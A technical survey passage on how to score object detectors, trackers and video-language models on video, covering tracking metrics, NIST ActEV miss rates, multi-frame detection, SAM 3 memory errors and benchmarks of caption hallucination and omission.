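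DetA = correct boxes / (correct boxes + misses + false boxes)

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

To find AssA, the tester takes each correct box, counts the frames in which its track covers its object, and divides that count by the number of frames in which the object, the track or both are present. AssA is the average of these results over all correct boxes. The full HOTA score is an average over 19 overlap thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, but the figures below use only one.

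In our clip, much depends on whether the car gets a new track number after the gap in frame 8:

| Score | Same track number | New track number | New number, and "truck" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IDF1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| DetA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AssA | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| HOTA | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The first two columns ignore the label, and the last gives the score for the car class alone. When the car gets a new track number, the first track covers four of its ten frames and the second covers two. AssA is therefore (4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2) / 6, or 0.33.

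The scores differ more on longer clips. Suppose a tracker locates a car in all 300 frames but changes the car's ID number halfway through. MOTA is 0.997, because there is one error in 300 appearances, while IDF1 is 0.5 and HOTA is 0.71. An analyst who needs to know whether the car at the checkpoint is the one that left the compound would learn almost nothing from MOTA.

None of these scores depends on when the misses happen, so missing an object when it first appears lowers them no more than missing it for the same number of frames just before it leaves view.

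Luiten and colleagues also describe Track-mAP, which applies average precision to whole tracks. VisDrone, a large benchmark of drone footage, has adopted it. A track matches an object if the frames containing both make up a large enough share of the frames containing either. With a threshold of 0.5, our car counts as found if its detections form one track, which covers 0.6 of its appearances. If a new track number splits them into two tracks, the better one covers only 0.4, so there are three errors: the car counts as missed and both tracks count as false.

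### Errors sorted by type

An engineer cannot tell from a single score what to fix. TIDE, by Bolya and colleagues, sorts errors into the types described earlier, such as misclassifications, badly placed boxes and missed objects. It then corrects one type at a time and measures how much average precision rises.

In our clip, the average precision for "car" is 0.5 because all the "car" boxes are right but cover only half of the appearances. Correcting the label in frame 7 raises the score by 0.10, to 0.6. TIDE corrects omissions by removing the missed appearances from the ground truth, which leaves five correct boxes for six appearances and raises the original score by 0.33, to 0.83. Correcting both kinds of error raises it by 0.50, to 1, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

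TIDE puts all four omissions into one category, although the three at the start delayed the report and the one in frame 8 broke the track. *TIVE* extends this kind of error breakdown to video. An error's type also doesn't establish its cause. Miller and colleagues found that most of the errors TIDE classifies as badly placed boxes came from the part of the detector that assigns labels.

### Misses at a fixed rate of false alarms

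Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Luiten and colleagues write that human observers in surveillance can easily ignore extra detections, while Sobti and colleagues want heavy penalties for them. Either position can be reasonable, depending on the number of false alarms. A tester can settle the matter by deciding how many false alarms an operator could handle and then measuring how much the system misses at that rate.

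The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach in its Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) evaluations, which began in 2018. They tested whether software could find activities in surveillance footage, such as a person opening a car boot. The main score in NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) is the miss rate, the share of true events that the system does not report, at a fixed number of false alarms per minute of video. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) gives the 2022 limit as 0.1 false alarms per minute, or six an hour.

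Measuring the miss rate at a fixed number of false alarms per hour works well for long footage with few events, because precision depends on how often events occur. Suppose a system finds five out of every six events and raises six false alarms an hour. In ten hours with 600 events, it finds 500 and raises 60 false alarms, so its precision is 89%. In ten hours with only six events, it finds five and raises 60 false alarms, so its precision is 8%. Its miss rate at six false alarms an hour is 17% in both cases. Ordinary benchmarks, where nearly every frame contains a labelled object, give little idea of how many false alarms a system would raise over hours of empty road.

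NIST's 2022 limit allowed six false alarms an hour for each activity. The 2024 plan lists 20 activities, so an operator watching for all of them could face 120 false alarms an hour at that limit.

Other rounds measured false alarms by their duration. The formula in NIST's *Phase3 ActEV 2021 SDL EvaluationPlan 20210803* (2021) is:

T_fa = (1/N_R) × Σ max(0, Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the number of events the system reports in frame i, Rᵢ is the true number, and N_R is the number of frames without the event. One of the scores in that plan was the miss rate at a T_fa of 0.02, which allows 72 seconds of false alarms per hour of empty footage. The main score was the average miss rate for all values of T_fa from zero up to a chosen limit *a*:

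nAUDC = (1/a) × ∫ P_miss(x) dx, from x = 0 to a

*TRECVID 2020* (2021) reports that the 2018 round counted false alarms and that the next two measured their duration, so results from different years are not directly comparable.

A tester could use the same calculation for objects, with each object's time in view as the event. Under the 2021 rules, if an event lasts at least a second, a report of it is correct if the two overlap by at least one second. A car in view for a minute could therefore count as found after a single second, and further gaps or reporting the car in several pieces would not lower the system's score. For events shorter than a second, the report has to cover half of the event. At 30 frames per second, our ten-frame car falls under this rule. The detector's longest unbroken run covers at most four frames, so the car counts as missed. If a tracker bridged the gap and reported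 frames 4 to 10 as one event, the car would count as found.

The 2021 plan also accounted for speed. If a system ran slower than real time, NIST scored it as if it had stopped when the time ran out and counted every later event as missed. Few other video benchmarks do this.

NIST's *ActEV* evaluation no longer runs. According to a static copy of its website, the original site is offline and nobody can submit results. But the scoring software is public, so testers can still use the method on their own footage.

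### Results on maritime, underwater and drone footage

Early tests of object detection on full motion video used scores designed for still images. *Evaluation of maritime object detection methods for full motion video applications* (Jaszewski, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) tested four statistical methods for detecting targets at sea in 30-frame-per-second video from aircraft. It based its criteria on the PASCAL VOC Challenge, a benchmark of ordinary photographs, and weighed detection quality against computing speed.

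Stability scores came later and have rarely been used on aerial video. In one of the clearest practical tests, done underwater, de Langis, Fulton and Sattar labelled about 105,000 frames of divers in the sea and in pools, taken from video at 20 frames per second (*Towards Robust Visual Diver Detection Onboard Autonomous Underwater Robots*). They scored detectors on stability as well as precision because a robot that works with divers has to keep them in view.

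Among the detectors fast enough for a robot, the largest version of SSD had the highest average precision, at 47.1%, compared with 41.0% for YOLOv4 and 33.4% for the smaller YOLOv4-Tiny. But the two YOLO models had the lowest fragment errors, less than half those of the SSD models. The largest SSD also had the worst jitter in the size and shape of its boxes. An SSD with a memory of earlier frames had slightly lower precision than most of the ordinary versions, but its detections were interrupted less often.

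The test probably makes all the detectors look steadier than they would be at sea, because de Langis and colleagues cut video with heavy blur or poor picture quality and left out any diver with only one detection. Speed could widen the gap between models. On a small onboard computer, YOLOv4-Tiny processed 35 frames per second and the most precise SSD only 8, so the SSD would skip more than half of the frames in a 20-frame-per-second video. Fragment error measured on every frame does not account for the skipped frames.

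Most published results on drone footage are still frame-level or tracking scores. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), which compares results across many aerial benchmarks, reports that a detector that treats each frame separately won the VisDrone video challenge. But among the organisers' baselines, the video detectors had a higher average precision (17.7 against 15.9). These comparisons were not controlled, since the models also differed in ways other than their use of several frames. The baselines are also several years old, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current detectors can do.

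The same analysis found that 13 of the 14 trackers with results performed worse at a lower frame rate. A benchmark score from 30-frame-per-second video may therefore overstate performance on video from a drone link that drops frames.

Clip length also matters. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) introduces DynUAV, a drone tracking benchmark with very small objects and a longer average clip than the earlier drone benchmarks it was compared with. Its developers argue that errors in position and identity build up until tracks drift or break apart. Short clips end before much of this can happen, so results from clips of a few seconds are not a reliable guide to how a tracker will perform over an hour.

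### The case for frame-level precision

Although mAP can mislead in many ways, a detector can't do well on frame-level scores by reporting nothing or by reporting everything. Most of the alternatives lack this advantage. A detector that finds nothing gets a perfect score on fragment error, as it does on the consistency score described earlier. Delay and stability scores therefore need some control on false alarms or misses, usually frame-level precision and recall.

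Per-frame scores also need less labelling. Delay, fragment error and HOTA all require ground truth that follows each object from frame to frame, which takes far longer to produce than boxes on separate frames. De Langis and colleagues had no such ground truth and had to reconstruct the divers' tracks by matching boxes in neighbouring frames. For the same budget, a tester could label single frames from many more flights and so cover more places, seasons and types of vehicle.

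More objects also make a result more reliable. The delay benchmark of Mao and colleagues contains about 102,000 object appearances but only 666 objects. Only six classes have more than 40 objects each, so the benchmark can't give a dependable delay score for every class. Frame-level scores count every appearance, but their advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest because 150 appearances of the same car are far from 150 independent tests.

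The best evidence for frame-level scores comes from Sobti and colleagues' own experiment. They ranked 13 detectors by how much they would find with an ideal tracker, then checked which score predicted that ranking better. Video recall had a rank correlation of 0.97, and ordinary frame recall had 0.93. When they split the clips into ten groups, the averages were 0.95 and 0.87. Frame recall is therefore a good guide for choosing between detectors that differ widely in quality, but a weaker one for detectors that are close together. MEGA had the highest frame recall of the 13, at 81.6% against 80.5% for RDN, but RDN came first once the tracker was added, as video recall had predicted.

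## Single-frame and multi-frame models compared on the same footage

A detector that processes each frame separately doesn't use its results from earlier frames, but many video systems combine frames. The fairest way to measure the benefit is to run single-frame and multi-frame versions of a model on the same footage. Extra frames usually help, but the gain ranges from none to very large.

### Several frames as one input

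The simplest way to give a network several frames is to stack them before they enter it. A colour photograph reaches a network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A stack of ten greyscale frames has ten grids, one for each moment. The network's first filters cover all the grids together, so they can respond to a spot that moves slightly from one grid to the next. Movement may make an object recognisable even when it is too small to identify by shape. Laielli (2012), in *Multi-Frame Object Detection*, used this idea to find objects as small as 3 by 3 pixels, though only in synthetic images.

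In *Multi-Frame Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Detection in Temporal Data*, Downs (2017) at the US Naval Postgraduate School compared single-frame and multi-frame detection of small birds in footage from a fixed webcam overlooking Monterey Bay in California. The birds were flying over the water, and in a single frame they often looked just like waves or debris. Downs trained two small networks that were identical except that one received a single frame and the other ten frames, taken at 4.8 frames per second. Each network divided the picture into 36 squares and predicted which contained a bird. Downs also ran the comparison on pedestrians filmed by fixed surveillance cameras.

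| Footage | Network | Occupied squares missed | Empty squares falsely reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | one frame | 97% | 0.19% | 0.04 |
| Birds | ten frames | 70% | 0.11% | 0.38 |
| Pedestrians | one frame | 66% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Pedestrians | ten frames | 20% | 3% | 0.82 |

Downs concludes that in the bird footage the extra frames reduced omissions more than false alarms. That is true in percentage points, but false alarms fell by a larger proportion, 42% against 28% for omissions. In number, the two kinds of error fell by similar amounts. Only 14% of the frames contained a bird, usually in one square, so about 39 in every 10,000 squares were occupied. The single-frame network missed 38 of these and the ten-frame network missed 27, while false alarms per 10,000 squares fell from 19 to 11.

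The extra frames did not help without suitable training. Downs first trained both networks on synthetic shapes moving across ocean waves. A ten-frame network trained without this step missed 99.3% of the occupied squares, more than the single-frame network did.

The ten-frame network reported on the sixth frame of each stack, so it also used the four frames that followed. Downs gives the resulting delay on live video as 0.45 seconds, but at 4.8 frames per second four frames take 0.83 seconds. Using later frames also produced a new kind of error, in which the network reported a bird in a square a few frames before the bird entered it.

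These were small networks with poor single-frame results, so they had a lot of room to improve. *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025) found that stacking three neighbouring frames raised AP@50 by 4.4 points, but the gain was marginal for the high-capacity YOLOv7. The paper suggests that YOLOv7 had less room to improve because it already performed so well on single frames.

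### Features borrowed from neighbouring frames

A second method combines frames inside the network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Flow-Guided Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection*, introduced FGFA, the detector whose delay and precision came up earlier. It works in five steps:

1. The network turns each frame into a feature map, a grid of filter responses.
2. A second network estimates how each part of the picture has moved between the current frame and each of the ten frames before and after it.
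3. The software shifts the neighbours' feature maps by that movement, so that the same object lines up in all of them.
4. At each position, it averages the maps, giving more weight to neighbours that resemble the current frame there.
5. The detector draws and labels its boxes using the averaged map.

If blur has weakened the responses to a cat in the current frame, stronger responses from sharper frames can bring them back up. Zhu and colleagues tested the steps separately on ImageNet VID and divided the objects by speed. An object counted as slow if its box overlapped its own position in nearby frames with an average IoU above 0.9, and as fast if the average was below 0.7. The scores are mean average precision:

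| Method | All objects | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 73.4 | 82.4 | 71.6 | 51.4 |
| Plain average of 21 frames | 72.0 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 44.6 |
| Weighted average | 74.3 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 52.3 |
| Weighted average along estimated motion | 76.3 | 83.5 | 75.8 | 57.6 |

The full method improved results most for fast objects, by 6.2 points, and by only about 1 point for slow ones. Averaging without following the motion made results for fast objects much worse because it mixed their features with those of the background. In aerial video, a parked car can also count as fast when the camera pans, so a system of this kind would need good motion estimates even for stationary targets.

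With a smaller network, half of the total gain came from using five frames instead of one, and using more than 21 added almost nothing. Waiting for the ten later frames also delayed each result by a third of a second at 30 frames per second.

### Detections linked into tracks

The third method leaves the detector unchanged and uses whole tracks to correct its results in individual frames. Seq-NMS, for example, replaces the score of each box with the average for its sequence. If a car scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7 in four frames, the average is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 now keeps the car in all four. But averaging can also remove a correct detection. Scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.375, so the same threshold now rejects the object even in the frame where the detector had found it.

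In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Seq-NMS raised the single-frame detector's score from 73.4 to 76.8, slightly more than FGFA did. Using both methods raised it to 78.4, so they were partly fixing different errors.

A tracker can also label an object by majority vote over the detector's labels so far in its track. In the earlier ten-second example, the detector labeled the car a truck for 30 frames after it came out from under the bridge. If the tracker keeps the same track under the bridge, the 69 earlier "car" labels outnumber the 30 "truck" labels, and the error disappears. If the tracker starts a new track after the bridge, "truck" leads by 30 votes at frame 180, and "car" doesn't overtake it until frame 211. Voting then doubles the length of the error from one second to two.

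Filling gaps has a similar risk, which is why Taherin and colleagues limited it to two frames on dashcam video. If the predicted box for a car 12 pixels long drifts by one pixel per frame, its IoU is still 0.71 after two frames but falls to 0.41 after five, too low to count as correct. The system has then added a false alarm and still missed the car.

The benefit of gap filling also depends on the baseline. The full system's AP@50 was about four points above the versions without gap filling, but only 0.8 points above YOLO26x run on every frame without a tracker. The versions without gap filling deleted an object at its first miss and skipped the detector on over a fifth of frames to save energy. Gap filling therefore largely recovered accuracy lost through other parts of the system. With two other detectors, the full system scored 0.5 to 1.2 points lower than the detector alone. Under stricter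 overlap rules, it scored 3.7 to 4.8 points lower with all three detectors because predicted boxes are less precise.

Checking detections over several frames can also remove false alarms. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a drone system that checks how each suspected person moves over time. On 4,200 frames with nobody in them, the check cut false alarms from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame at the lowest threshold. Most of the false alarms came from one video of swaying vegetation. Because the footage contained no people, this test cannot show how many real people the check would reject.

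### SAM 3

Newer systems give the tracker a memory of what each object looks like. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". On each frame, a detector looks for matching objects, while a tracker compares the picture with stored features from earlier frames to predict where each known object is now. The system then matches the two sets of outlines and starts a new track for any unmatched detection.

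Carion and colleagues replaced the memory tracker with simple linking and kept the same detector. The scores are pHOTA, a version of the HOTA tracking score:

| Footage | Simple linking | Memory tracker | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-V, a general video collection | 55.7 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| Web video | 68.2 | 69.9 | 78.4 |
| Smart glasses | 60.0 | 63.6 | 72.3 |

Adding memory raised the score by 1.7 to 3.6 points, but the system still scored 8.5 to 12.5 points below people. None of these datasets contains aerial footage, and the score does not distinguish between objects the system lost and objects it confused with others.

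The system delays its output by 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second, to check new tracks. It keeps a track only if the detector finds the object in at least 8 of the 16 frames in that window. This rule removes brief false alarms, but it also removes any vehicle visible for only seven frames between two buildings. If the detector finds a faint object in 40% of frames at random, a new track has about a 61% chance of being deleted. A later detection can start another track, but this delays the first report further.

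Every 16 frames, the system also refreshes the tracker's memory with a confident detection that closely matches the current track, so the tracker has a reference other than its own predictions. Carion and colleagues report that these measures improved results across their test sets.

### Errors that memory adds

A tracker that stores its own predictions can carry a mistake into later frames. If it attaches to the wrong car while another vehicle blocks the view, it saves the wrong car's appearance and uses that to search the next frame. In an example from *SAMITE* (2025), another vehicle starts to cover the target car at frame 100, and by frame 125 the tracker is following the wrong car. A step that corrects the tracker's memory returns it to the right car by frame 175.

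*SAM3Dual* (2026) points out that following the wrong object counts as two errors, a false alarm on that object and an omission of the right one. It found the problem especially when a target disappeared and came back far from where it had been, near something similar. For an analyst, this may be worse than a lost track, because an unbroken track that has moved to another car looks like a success, with no gap to signal that something is uncertain.

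Better memory management reduces the problem. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) found that errors built up in SAM 2, which replaced its oldest memories with new ones. SAM 3 was much better but still improved with more careful memory rules. *SENTRY* (2026) gave several existing trackers stricter rules about what to store, and false memories fell by more than a third. Errors from covering the wrong area fell by 9.6%, but errors from missing the target did not change.

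A model can also keep tracking an object after it has left the picture. SAM 3 hides an established track once the frames without a matching detection outnumber the frames with one. If the detector found a car in 300 frames before it left, this rule alone would allow an outline on the empty road for another ten seconds at 30 frames per second. The tracker separately estimates whether the object is still visible, which should normally prevent this, but tests should include objects that leave after a long time in view.

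SAM 3 deletes the newer of two tracks if both overlap the same detection, with an IoU of at least 0.1, in at least eight frames of the checking window. The rule is meant to remove duplicates created when the tracker loses an object that the detector still finds. In a dense crowd or a packed car park, it could also delete the track of a real second object if the detector draws one outline round both objects. A tester can check for this by comparing the number of tracks with the number of objects in the ground truth.

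Systems that save computation can be late to report new objects. Taherin and colleagues' system skips the detector when its confidence in the objects it is already tracking is high. A newly arrived car has no track, so the system can't report it until the detector next runs. At the dataset's five frames per second, the rules allow almost three seconds between runs, but the detector ran on about 80% of frames, so most delays would be much shorter.

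### Which omissions extra frames can repair

Extra frames can help a detector find an object it would otherwise miss if nearby frames contain information that the current one lacks. The detector may have found the object just before or after it blurred, or the object may move differently from everything around it, as the birds did. The results for fast objects and pedestrians suggest that such misses are common.

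A stationary object gives a network much less information. Downs found that the ten-frame network often missed people who stood or sat still, including one reading a book, and sometimes detected a motionless group only while somebody else was walking past. This matters for detecting parked vehicles. Downs left moving-camera footage, in which even stationary objects move across the picture, to later research.

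More frames also don't help much if an object is equally hard to recognise in all of them. A bird that was too faint to detect in one frame was usually too faint in the frames around it, and if it stayed in view for 100 frames it added 100 omissions. Objects the detector wasn't trained on pose a similar problem. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 has difficulty with fine distinctions such as aircraft types, especially in unusual imagery such as thermal video. The tracker cannot follow an aircraft that the detector never detects, but further training on a few labelled examples helped the detector adapt to new kinds of object.

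In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026), even the best method for combining detections across frames scored slightly below the single-frame detector, with a mean average precision of 0.8863 compared with 0.8866. However, the detector had already been trained on the test images, so it probably made fewer errors than it would on new footage, leaving fewer for the multi-frame methods to correct.

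Tracking may help with late first detections, but only in recorded footage. The detector in the ten-second example missed the car for its first 45 frames. With a recording, software can track the car backwards from the first detection, which may recover many of those frames. A live system has no track to extend until the detector first finds the car, so the warning still comes a second and a half late.

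## Caption tests of video-language models

A tracker loses an object when its detector stops finding it, but a video-language model can lose one earlier because it usually receives only a small selection of the frames. Software picks these frames, often at even intervals. A vision network turns each frame into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for part of the picture. A language model then uses the tokens and the user's request to write an answer.

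A caption can omit an object that is visible in the video because no sampled frame shows it, because the visual tokens don't preserve enough detail, or because the model doesn't mention it despite having enough detail. The caption looks the same in each case.

### What sampling and compression remove

Suppose the software samples 16 evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip, or one every 3.75 seconds. If a vehicle appears for one second between two buildings, the chance that a sampled frame shows it is 1/3.75, or about 27%. In the other 73% of cases, even a perfect model would miss the vehicle because no sampled frame shows it. Sampling one frame per second (60 frames) would catch every such appearance once. Catching each one at least twice, to show the model which way the vehicle was going, would take two frames per second (120 frames).

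Even when an object stays in view for longer, a video-language model has far fewer chances to recognize it than a detector does. A car that takes ten seconds to cross the picture appears in two or three of the model's 16 frames, while a detector running at 30 frames per second processes 300 frames in that time.

Compression mainly affects small objects. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a car measuring 12 by 6 pixels fills 9% of that area, and the same token also has to represent the road around it. Many models then merge or drop tokens to save computation. *SkyVLaM* (2026), a model for drone video, keeps a sparse set of tokens for the passage of time and a selected dense set for detail. Commercial services differ widely in how much they keep. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, sent the same clips to six models and found that the number of input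 tokens per second of video varied twelvefold.

Sampling more frames solves only part of the problem. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that annotators wrote about brief events in web, game, industrial and other video. Of the 609 events the researchers timed, 87.7% lasted no more than a second. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. The scoring was strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it under every ordering of the options. Denser sampling helped some models, but many errors remained in a subset where people had checked that the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer.

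Software can also choose frames by their content. A method in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) treats brief events as departures from an otherwise stable shot. When limited to a few frames, it caught more sub-second anomalies than general-purpose sampling methods did.

### ARGUS: false statements and missing details

In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) measured what models get wrong and what they leave out when they describe a video freely. They collected 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, mostly stock footage, YouTube clips and first-person recordings. Each video has a human-written caption, and the captions average 477 words. The researchers asked 23 models to describe each video in great detail, usually from 16 frames.

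GPT-4o, a language model, then compared each sentence of the video-language model's caption with the human caption and labelled it supported, contradicted or undetermined. It also classed each sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action, and identified the line of the human caption used as evidence. Any sentence not labelled supported counted as a hallucination, the usual term in this field for a statement without a basis in the video. The term covers misclassifications, false alarms, and wrong actions and colours.

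The scoring software matches each sentence in the model's caption to a line of the human caption. The base cost of a match is:

- 1 if the human caption does not support the sentence
- 0 if it supports the sentence and the sentence is a summary or visual description
- 0 if it supports the sentence, the sentence describes an action, and the match is to the line that supports it
- 1 if it supports an action sentence but the match is to any other line

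Actions also have to come in the right order. Each time an action sentence follows one that belongs later in the human caption, the software adds a penalty of 0.1. It looks for the set of matches with the lowest total cost, then divides by the worst possible total:

hallucination cost = 100 × lowest total / [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported action sentences. Suppose a caption has ten sentences and the human caption supports seven of them. Four of the seven describe actions, and one pair of actions is in the wrong order. The total is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 and the worst possible total is 6 + 0.6 = 6.6, so the hallucination cost is 3.1 / 6.6, or 47%. The cost is usually higher than the share of unsupported sentences, which is 30% in this example.

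To calculate the omission cost, the software checks whether the model's caption supports each sentence of the human caption. A sentence about the main vehicle therefore counts as much as one about the colour of a wall.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, but its omission cost was around 60%. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained further on preferred answers had a hallucination cost almost as low, at 45%, but an omission cost of 85%. Rawal and colleagues suggest that this model avoids uncertain content. Most of the 23 models omitted more than they hallucinated, although models with a high cost of one kind tended to have a high cost of the other (a correlation of 0.65).

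Frame sampling probably explains little of the omission in this test. In a 26-second clip, 16 frames are only 1.6 seconds apart. When Rawal and colleagues increased the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos, omission costs fell for all five models, but only by 1.8% to 9.7%. Hallucination fell for three of the models and fluctuated for the other two. The models' captions were about half as long as the human ones, but average caption length and omission cost were almost uncorrelated across models.

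The method's main weakness is that it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the human caption doesn't mention it. If a model correctly reports a flower in the background that the annotator left out, the model's score gets worse. About two-thirds of the hallucinations were statements that the human caption neither supported nor contradicted, so some of them may have been true.

To check the judge, Rawal and colleagues showed 26 graduate students the videos along with the judge's verdict on each line. The students agreed with 91% of the verdicts. For 8% of all lines, the judge flagged a hallucination but the students thought the line was right, which accounts for most of the disagreements. If the judge flags 40 lines in every 100, roughly eight of the 40 may therefore be true. The students could see each verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

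The omission cost has the opposite weakness. If the annotator and the model both miss a parked car, the score doesn't change.

### NOAH: an event that does not fit the story

Models may also leave out things that they could have recognised. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) suspected that models favour a coherent story over what the frames show. They made 9,000 test videos by inserting clips from other videos into 1,000 videos of everyday activities. Each clip was very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the original video, and came at the start, middle or end. It lasted at least an eighth as long as the original, so that frame sampling would rarely skip it.

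The models wrote captions and answered yes-or-no questions. "Existence" questions asked whether an event was in the video. "Narrative" questions asked about events that would fit the story, some real and some made up by the researchers. The questions came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right.

| Model | Inserted events omitted | Original events omitted | Events hallucinated | Existence pairs right | Narrative pairs right |
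|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1% | 15.3% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.1% | 26.3% | 13.6% | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 34.4% | 39.3% | 24.7% | 93.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.1% | 37.3% | 22.3% | 97.0% | 53.6% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 85.9% | 78.2% | 52.4% | 29.0% | 27.6% |

The first three columns are averages per caption. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated at least one event in 44% of its captions and left out at least one original event in 57%. Some hallucinations were invented links. For example, one model described a nonexistent transition between two scenes of a resort advertisement. In an example of an omission, a model left out a noise meter that interrupted a vacuum cleaner advertisement.

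GPT-4o omitted inserted events much more often than original ones, as the story explanation predicts, but both Qwen models omitted original events slightly more often. Lee and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on three older models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, for example, omitted 68% of the inserted events when given the clip alone and 83% when the clip was part of a longer video. However, it received eight frames of the clip when the clip was alone and only one when it was part of the longer video, so the difference in frames may explain part of the increase.

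The evidence on hallucination is easier to interpret, because the combined video kept all eight original frames and added one. Hallucination rose in all three models, but only by 3% to 8% of its earlier level. A preference for coherent stories therefore seems to cause some of the errors, though probably not most.

mPLUG-Owl3's omission rate for the inserted event fell from 57% with 8 frames to 34% with 64, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video's stayed at about 75%. These rates do not apply directly to FMV because continuous aerial footage has few abrupt cuts, except where an operator switches cameras.

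### Yes-or-no questions compared with free description

Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 97% of the existence pairs correctly but left the inserted event out of 35% of its captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on the questions but much better on the captions. A tester who used only questions would have wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemini for describing footage.

Questions are easier for a model than captions in one respect, because they name the thing to look for. A question test is a fair measure of how well a model serves an analyst who wants to know whether there is a white truck at the gate. But an analyst who needs a summary of footage that nobody has watched doesn't know what to ask about.

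Models can also answer questions by guessing. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of a balanced set right, so many tests use pairs of questions. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes VideoHallucer as containing 976 pairs, each with one basic question and one about something false. Random guessing gets both answers right in 25% of such pairs. When Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o some of the questions without video, it got 32.5% of the pairs right, and 61% in one category, so some answers can be guessed from wording and general knowledge.

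In one example, a model confirmed that a clip contained a single chameleon but described two in its caption. In a test on 50 videos, each model answered true-or-false questions made from the sentences of its own captions. Models' accuracy on these questions had a correlation of −0.48 with the hallucination cost of their captions, so answering questions and captioning accurately are related abilities, but a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

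In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the false sentences in complete captions. Given video without sound, Gemini 3 Flash found an average of 37% of them, and about 55% of the sentences it flagged were false. The 72-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN 2+ found only 5%, even though it scored slightly higher on Video-MME, a popular multiple-choice test (74.0% against 73.2%). A supplier's multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can check a report.

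### Captions from newer models

The models in ARGUS and NOAH date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues tested newer ones on 500 videos lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. They avoided the main weakness of ARGUS by having five annotators check each sentence against the video itself, and they used the majority judgment. In captions by Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 24.1% of sentences were wrong, or four or five in a typical caption of about 19 sentences. At least one sentence was wrong in 91.1% of its captions. Qwen3-VL 32B was slightly worse, with errors in 26.5% of sentences and 94.0% of captions. The study did not measure omissions.

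Khedia and colleagues measured both, using captions that annotators checked in August 2026. Six models described 196 short clips, with a median length of ten seconds. Each model wrote an overview of the whole clip and separate descriptions of about four shorter time windows. Trained annotators watched the clip, corrected the text and recorded the type of each error. The error columns below give the share of captions with at least one such error in a window:

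| Model | Overviews accepted unchanged | Factual error | Important omission | Camera misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% | 12.5% |

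The top four models are too close to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B are also statistically indistinguishable on overviews, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the shortest captions and omitted the most, while Qwen3.8-27B made the most factual errors.

These omission rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones in ARGUS because the two tests use different standards. Khedia and colleagues counted only missing information central to the clip, whereas ARGUS counts every unsupported sentence of a long human caption. The true rates are probably higher than Khedia and colleagues reported, because their annotators recorded errors only in text they rejected, and people correcting a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

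One of the errors began when Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook one person's two hands in a household clip for two people. It described them wringing out a cloth together, but the clip showed one person sprinkling liquid on the cloth and wiping a tiled wall.

The "camera misread" column counts cases where a model mistook camera movement, or effects such as cuts and reflections, for something happening in the scene. In a product clip, the camera moved forward past some small dark objects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described them as rolling towards the viewer. This kind of error could be serious in aerial footage, where the camera moves almost constantly. Three of the six models also had their overviews rejected more often for handheld footage than for tripod footage, by 13 to 26 percentage points.

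How closely people read also affects the result. Annotators found important omissions in 11.5% of captions when they read the overviews and in 17.9% when they checked the time windows. They found camera errors in 2.7% and 12.8%, respectively. Part of the increase is because the windows contain more text and include a field for camera movement. Even so, for 35% of the overviews that annotators accepted, the same annotator rejected at least one window.

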